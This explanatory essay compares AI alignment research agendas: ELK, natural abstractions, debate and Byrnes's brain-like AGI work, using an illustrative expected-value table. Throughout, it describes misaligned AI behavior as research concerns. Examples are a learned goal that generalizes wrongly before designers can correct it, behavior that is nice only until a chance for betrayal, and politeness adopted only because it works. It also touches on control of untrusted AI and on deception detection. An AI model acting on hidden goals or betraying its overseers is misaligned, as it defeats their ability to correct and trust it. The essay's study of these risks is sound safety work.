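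Better rewards would still leave the problem of inner alignment. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a robot is rewarded for putting strawberries in a metal bucket. Strawberries are the only red things nearby and the bucket is the brightest source of light, so the robot learns to throw red things at lights, even though every reward it gets is correct. Outside its training environment, it might tear off someone's red nose and throw it at a streetlight. A reporter might reveal what goal the robot had learned, and its designers could then correct it, but only if they thought to ask before the robot got out.

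Some new situations also raise questions that more facts can't answer. Suppose the guard proposes to vaporize the diamond and keep a perfect record that a machine could use to rebuild it. The owners may know everything that will happen and still disagree about whether the diamond is safe. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* presents this as a general problem for ELK, which tries to avoid the difficulty of learning human values. How people extend their concepts to new cases depends partly on what they care about, so an AI that has learned only their current concepts can't predict how they would extend them.

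ARC's 2021 report limited ELK to questions with unambiguous answers. That limit is reasonable for detecting theft but less so for giving an AGI a goal, because the easiest way for a powerful planner to satisfy "keep the diamond safe" may be an ambiguous case. This is the best support for Byrnes's view that reading the world-model is only part of the problem.

Wentworth has a more direct plan for motivation. In *The Plan*, his 2023 statement of strategy, he hopes to understand abstraction well enough to look through an AI's concepts, choose a good one as a target, and redirect the AI's planning toward it ("Retarget the Search"). The *Natural abstractions* entry in Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, explains how this would work. Researchers would find the components that work like a utility function, which scores outcomes, and replace calls to them with calls to the user's values,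 expressed in the AI's own concepts.

This plan targets the error Byrnes fears. It also fits his picture of AGI unusually well, because he expects a learned value function separate from the world-model, which would give designers something definite to edit. They would still need to find a usable concept of the user's values. *Convergence of abstractions* notes that an AI that optimizes for human values needs a sufficiently precise version of the concepts in which people hold them. The edit also might not last, because a retargeted AGI that kept learning could drift away from its new goal unless the reward function supported that goal. Wentworth's plan would then need Byrnes's research on reward functions. Byrnes might also need Wentworth's methods to check whether his reward function had worked.

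### Can a reporter keep up?

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different objection to ELK in 2022. He expected AIs' abilities to suddenly extend far beyond their training at some point, and he thought the reporter would fail then. He imagined an observer scanning the brains of mammals throughout evolution. The observer decodes the visual cortex and finds hunger, but the animals can't yet represent genetic fitness, so the observer plans to correct their motives once they can. Then humans appear, and most of their new knowledge accumulates in culture, where the observer's tools for adjusting genes are too slow to reach it. An AI might likewise gain its most important abilities through some process other than gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks), and its concepts could quickly become unreadable.

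Christiano replied that Soares was picturing the reporter as an outside AI trying to decode an alien mind, whereas ARC wanted a reporter that changes with the model. If developers have a good reporter before a small training step, they only need to find a good one after it. He also listed ways an AI might gain abilities other than through training, such as searching internally for better strategies or working out how to think better. He considered some of these real problems but saw none that clearly defeated ELK, and he asked Soares for a concrete example of thinking that a reporter couldn't follow.

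Another commenter objected that this demand assumes away the hardest part, because researchers who can't yet describe the main difficulty precisely will make progress on the difficulties they can describe and miss it. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant examples of particular approaches failing, not anything formal. He also said that existing alignment proposals fail for much more basic reasons than the sudden change Soares feared.

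Christiano has the stronger argument about whether to continue. A reporter that learns alongside the AI need not fail when the AI forms new concepts, and Soares didn't show why the small steps must become impossible. But Christiano's answer depends on starting with a good reporter, and nobody had produced one that met ARC's worst-case standard. If the AI redesigns its own thinking, his answer also depends on the AI already having good motives, because his core hope was that an aligned AI would try to keep its thinking aligned. Byrnes is trying to work out how to give an AI those motives.

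### Work on the two agendas since

Soares liked Wentworth's intuitions and his ambition to solve the whole problem, but he was also "unimpressed" by the technical work on natural abstractions whenever he looked closely at the mathematics. Another critic complained that Wentworth promises useful concepts, but his results are about random variables and causal diagrams, and there is no sign that they could identify the abstractions in a real language model.

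The 2025 paper partly addresses the complaint about the mathematics, since its conditions for translation are simple and general. It does less to address the complaint about real models. Shallow Review estimates that there are one to ten full-time researchers, and the outputs it lists through 2025 are mostly theory, including condensation, Sam Eisenstat's separate theory of concepts. Researchers are still choosing what the theory should explain. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, for instance, proposes a varied set of example concepts for checking the mathematics of natural latents.

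The strongest empirical work on Shallow Review's list comes from outside Wentworth's group. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. They found that vision and language models agree more about which things are similar as the models get larger. This supports Wentworth's view, but two models could agree closely about similarity in general and still differ over the one concept that an ELK reporter needs.

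ARC turned to a more indirect approach to ELK. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* aims to locate hidden structure by searching for the reason behind correlations in a model's output. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. The rules don't mention gliders, just as the laws of physics don't mention strawberries, but a glider can explain why distant sensors give related readings. In the vault, several cameras normally agree because there is a diamond in front of them, but they could also agree because someone has tampered with them all. A method that could distinguish these reasons would raise an alarm without translating every concept the AI has. ARC chose the Game of Life for its simplicity and expects the same ideas to apply to messier AI systems.

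Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher who led the study of AlphaZero's chess concepts, was not impressed by most attempts to solve ELK. He said they often reinvented existing methods, and he preferred to tie the problem to a practical goal, such as extracting new scientific knowledge from the protein-structure program AlphaFold. He was more enthusiastic about natural abstractions, which he considered plausibly true and extremely useful if true. The other idea he found especially promising was debate, which Byrnes also passes over.

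The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hopes to avoid ELK. His proposed "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he describes training it to express its hidden variables in natural language from the start. The AI would then assign a probability to the statement "The diamond is in the vault", and nobody would have to search for that statement among unlabeled numbers. The designers would still have to make sure that the AI meant the same thing by the statement as people do. Bengio's approach also depends on choosing how the AI represents the world, a choice that Byrnes doesn't expect the developers of a brain-like AGI to have.

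Byrnes's own priorities have stayed much the same. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he wrote that he is working on the same main threat model as in 2019, and described the year's theme as trying to solve the technical alignment problem.

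## How much does the choice depend on his forecast of future AI?

Byrnes kept this threat model through the arrival of chatbots and then of coding agents. If it turns out to be wrong, some of his reasons for passing over the four agendas fail with it and others survive. His choice breaks down into four questions:

- Which kind of AI is coming?
- Does the agenda address the main obstacle to making that kind safe?
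- Will other people do the work anyway?
- Is Byrnes well placed to do it?

Byrnes answers the first question explicitly, putting the probability of brain-like AGI at well over 50%. He answers the second for debate and AI-assisted oversight, where he says the obstacle is the AI's motives. For ELK and natural abstractions, readers have to infer his answer from his remarks about world-models.

In *My AGI safety research—2025 review, ’26 plans*, Byrnes writes that the brain-like scenario is even more under-resourced than the language-model one, "by far." For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun published a design for machine intelligence in 2022. Byrnes wrote a response arguing that the design had an unsolved alignment problem, and he calls himself "arguably the only person on Earth" trying to solve it.

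Byrnes's background suits work on brain-like AGI, but he doesn't simply do what comes easily to him. He compares his 2024 research, mostly neuroscience, to zipping down a street. In 2025 he tried to apply it to alignment, which he compares to wading through waist-deep mud. He switched because he thought he could do the most good in alignment.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher has to choose between working on debate and designing reward functions. The table uses invented numbers, in arbitrary units, to show how much good each option would do in two possible futures.

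| | AGI comes from language models | AGI is brain-like |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 10 | 1 |
| Reward functions | 0.5 | 6 |

At an 80% chance of brain-like AGI, debate is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, and reward functions are worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 6 = 4.9. If the chance is p, the totals are 10 − 9p and 0.5 + 5.5p, which are equal when p is about 66%. Below that, debate is the better choice. Byrnes puts the chance at "well over 50%", which could be above or below 66%.

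The choice also depends on personal fit, so two people with the same forecast can be right to choose differently. If Byrnes would be only half as good at debate research as the table assumes, he should stay with reward functions unless his forecast falls below 45%. A machine learning engineer who shares his 80% forecast might be only half as good at reward functions because she knows no neuroscience. Her totals would be 2.8 for debate and 2.45 for reward functions, so she should work on debate.

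The 6 may be too high. Byrnes has two rough plans for aligning a brain-like AGI. One is to plant good desires in it and hope they last as it learns, and the other is to give it something like human social instincts. He thinks both have severe problems that may have no solution. His biggest worry about the second is that human instincts might have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society with some balance of power. If that worry lowers the 6 to 3, debate is the better choice even at 80%, unless debate's own prospects should be lowered similarly.

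### If language models get there

Byrnes's objection to debate is much weaker if AGI develops from language models. The debater he imagines looks for any way to win because reinforcement learning built all of its behavior. A language model learns from human text first, and reinforcement learning then mostly selects among habits it already has. *Foom & Doom 2* illustrates this with a partly made-up example about a difficult proof. An untrained model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing the proof. Training on text raises the chance to 0.1%, human feedback raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems raises it to 30%. Training on text therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 50 factors of ten. But these figures measure only ability, and a small amount of reinforcement learning could still have a large effect on motives.

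Two of his objections to RRM also weaken. Developers could use today's language models, which don't much worry him, as the first assistants. And the penalty that keeps a model close to its imitative behavior makes sense if the model has such behavior. But his example of the AI that spends six months planning a company still applies to any system that keeps learning on the job.

Byrnes even gives a reason to work on oversight for language models. He describes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as a trade in which developers get more competence but also more behavior that is nice only until a chance for betrayal comes along. He suggests that fixing faulty training tasks, and perhaps amplified oversight, could improve the "exchange rate." He doesn't know whether this training could ever add competence without adding any of that behavior.

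His doubt that ELK can keep up with millions of changing concepts matters less if a model's weights stay fixed after release, but his distinction between knowing and wanting applies to any AI.

Byrnes's forecast hardly affects his choice about natural abstractions, because Wentworth's hypothesis is about many kinds of mind. Whether others will do the work anyway depends on how broadly one defines it. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, a 2023 dialogue, someone evaluating Wentworth's grant application said, in a deliberately crude summary, that Wentworth was working on identifying an AI's concepts, "just like everyone else these days." The evaluator saw the same theme in Christiano's research and in some of Anthropic's. That makes the topic sound crowded, but the small head count in Shallow Review suggests that few people work on natural abstractions itself.

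All of this assumes that an AGI developed from language models would still resemble them, which Byrnes doubts. He thinks developers could build such an AGI only by relying much more on reinforcement and much less on imitation, and by letting the system learn continuously. Those changes would remove his reasons for trusting today's models, and his objections to debate and RRM would apply again. Research on reward functions would also become more useful. If it were worth 3 in that future instead of 0.5, the line in the example would fall from 66% to 58%.

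Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, challenged the division in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*. He expects many or most of the techniques he thinks about to transfer between language models and systems like MuZero. He also thinks that if MuZero's approach comes back, it will probably use language models as components. His examples of transferable techniques were training on human feedback, interpretability, and control, which means limiting the damage an untrusted AI can do. Byrnes argues against relying on human feedback because he expects a brain-like AGI to exploit the errors in any learned model of human ratings. Greenblatt's case is stronger for interpretability, which Byrnes supports as part of a plan. Greenblatt didn't list debate, but if it transferred well enough to be worth more than about 3.6 in the brain-like future, it would be the better choice at 80%.

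### How the forecast has changed

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes said he didn't think language models could become AGI, but he was "just not that confident" about this and endorsed thinking hard about the possibility that they could. In his review that December, he gave two answers for why he doesn't work on language models. The "diplomatic" answer was that nobody knows what form AGI will take, so different researchers should prepare for different forms. The "undiplomatic" answer was that language models would probably plateau before reaching AGI. He admitted that they hadn't plateaued yet, and joked that it would happen any day now.

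Two months later, in an interview with Liron Shapira, he withdrew the word "plateau." Chess engines haven't plateaued, he said, because they keep getting better at chess. He now says that language models will never match the human brain in some respects. He conceded that they have become more powerful than he would have guessed if pressed. He also said he hadn't yet installed a coding agent.

The new claim is harder to refute. Measurements of progress would reveal a plateau, but a permanent weakness in some respects is compatible with any amount of progress in others. Byrnes says the weakness is in building on new knowledge. A language model stores most of its knowledge in its weights, which don't change while it works, so it has to hold anything new in its context window, the limited text it can consider at once. He thinks a model might invent a new mathematical concept but couldn't spend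 months building further concepts on top of it. As something close to a test, he imagines spending a year developing a strange programming language and keeping it off the internet. He guesses that Claude Code would be worse at using it than he would.

Shapira asked whether developers could fix this with a program that takes notes on the model's work and retrains it every few days. Byrnes answered that people shouldn't generalize from coding, because AI companies have put enormous effort into it. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't explain why retraining would fail. Later he said that language models can't keep adding good new knowledge to their weights in an open-ended way, and that if someone found a way to make them do it, the models would become less friendly and more ruthless. If he is right about the ruthlessness, his choice depends less on whether he is right about the limit, because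 models without that limit would have the problem he is working on.

Shapira had also been struck by how obedient Claude Code remained as it became more capable. Byrnes replied that Claude's niceness is not evidence "one way or the other" about more powerful future AI. When people are kind, they usually aren't secretly plotting something, and a model that imitates people picks up that pattern along with the kindness. An AI that learned only from reward, by contrast, might be polite only because politeness works. In Byrnes's example, someone with no social drives watches a man named Ahmed wait in line and get ice cream. The observer learns that waiting in line leads to ice cream, but doesn't start wanting to wait in line or caring whether Ahmed gets his turn.

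This is a good argument about an AI that does no imitation, but it assumes the forecast, so it can't support it. Someone who expects AGI to be developed from Claude can reasonably treat Claude's behavior as evidence, and give it less weight as developers add more reinforcement learning. Byrnes reasons about language models in much the same way, since he is more comfortable with those that predate heavy reinforcement learning than with later ones.

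### What would count as evidence?

In the same interview, Shapira cited charts from METR, an organization that evaluates AI, which estimate that AI agents can handle tasks several hours long, perhaps as long as fourteen. He acknowledged that the top figure was uncertain because the test was becoming too easy. Such progress is evidence against a plateau, but weaker evidence against Byrnes's revised claim that language models struggle more the further they get from their training data. Byrnes says they succeed at Olympiad mathematics because they have seen tens of thousands of published problems, and only so many techniques solve them. Shapira objected that every proof consists of the same few kinds of step, so almost anything can count as similar to what came before. This is a good objection, because an explanation that can fit any success after the fact predicts very little.

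A more direct test of originality is to ask a model for a method as good as one people invented recently, which the model hasn't seen. Byrnes would expect the model to fail, so a success would count against his view, though a single task would be weak evidence either way. Machines have already produced new mathematics, which counts against any broad claim that they can't do original work.

Even if Byrnes is right about originality, AI could speed up research considerably by doing the well-defined parts while people still supply most of the new ideas. Faster research might bring brain-like AGI sooner. Byrnes expects that if language models did become AGI, they would then invent the more dangerous, brain-like kind. Rapid progress in language models would therefore be better evidence that they will transform research before brain-like AGI arrives than that it will never arrive.

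The table leaves out the order of events, which also matters. If language models do much of the alignment research before anyone builds a brain-like AGI, people will need ways to check that research, and debate could be one of them. In his comments, Byrnes rejects this kind of reason for delaying work on brain-like AGI, because nobody will know how far away AGI is, or how long the preparation takes, until it is too late.

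### McGrath's choice

McGrath made almost the opposite choice, favoring natural abstractions and debate. He likes that researchers can study natural abstractions through both formal theory and experiments, and that they can put debate into practice to some extent before very powerful systems exist. Neither reason requires him to predict which algorithm will lead to AGI.

Byrnes gives up that advantage. He notes that neuroscience has many existing experiments to draw on, but nobody can experiment on a brain-like AGI because none exists. He opens his 2025 review with a saying about the fear of "succeeding at something that doesn't really matter." McGrath's approach protects better against years of theorizing that no experiment can correct, while Byrnes's, if his forecast is right, protects better against years of successful experiments on the wrong kind of system.

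In a discussion about pausing AI development, McGrath warned that when people declare a question out of empirical reach and calculate expected values from their prior beliefs, a factual disagreement becomes a conflict, because neither side can win over third parties with better evidence. The table has this weakness, since nobody can measure the 10 or the 6. McGrath suggested checking whether crude, detectable forms of AI deception appear before undetectable ones. In 2026, Byrnes plans to work out which parts of his proposals people could test in advance, which would give his side of the table some evidence too.

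### Should everyone make the same bet?

If every researcher accepted the 80% forecast and used the table alone, all of them would work on reward functions, and the field would have almost no useful results if AGI came from language models. The table leads to this poor allocation because it ignores how many people already work on each problem. Suppose the second researcher on an agenda adds half as much as the first, the third adds a third as much as the first, and so on. Nine researchers who all accept 80% would then do best with six on reward functions and three on debate. Researchers can therefore divide their work between the two agendas even if they all agree on the forecast.

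The number of people already working on a problem can also matter more than the forecast. If nine people work on debate and nobody works on reward functions, the next researcher should choose reward functions as long as brain-like AGI has more than about an 8% chance. That figure assumes that returns fall steeply as researchers are added, and real returns may fall more slowly. But if Byrnes is right that so few people are preparing for brain-like AGI, his choice could be reasonable even for someone who thinks his forecast is probably wrong. He doesn't want everyone to copy him. To people who worry that language models could wipe out humanity, he says, "Great. Go work on LLM safety."

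His position is less hedged than the field's. He uses his forecast to decide which AI to study, which obstacle matters most, and how much to learn from the behavior of current models, so an error in it would affect several of his answers at once. A single researcher can accept that risk, because mastering a subject takes years and splitting those years among four agendas might produce nothing useful on any of them. The risk is greater for a funder or training program that adopts one person's forecast and uses it to direct dozens of people's work.

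Dividing funding among many agendas works only if the projects don't undermine each other. Byrnes writes that practically everyone in the field, himself included, thinks many of their colleagues' projects would make things worse if they succeeded. A funder that took those judgments seriously couldn't simply fund every agenda. It would have to decide which projects are just unlikely to help and which could do harm, and people's answers to that also depend on the kind of AI they expect.
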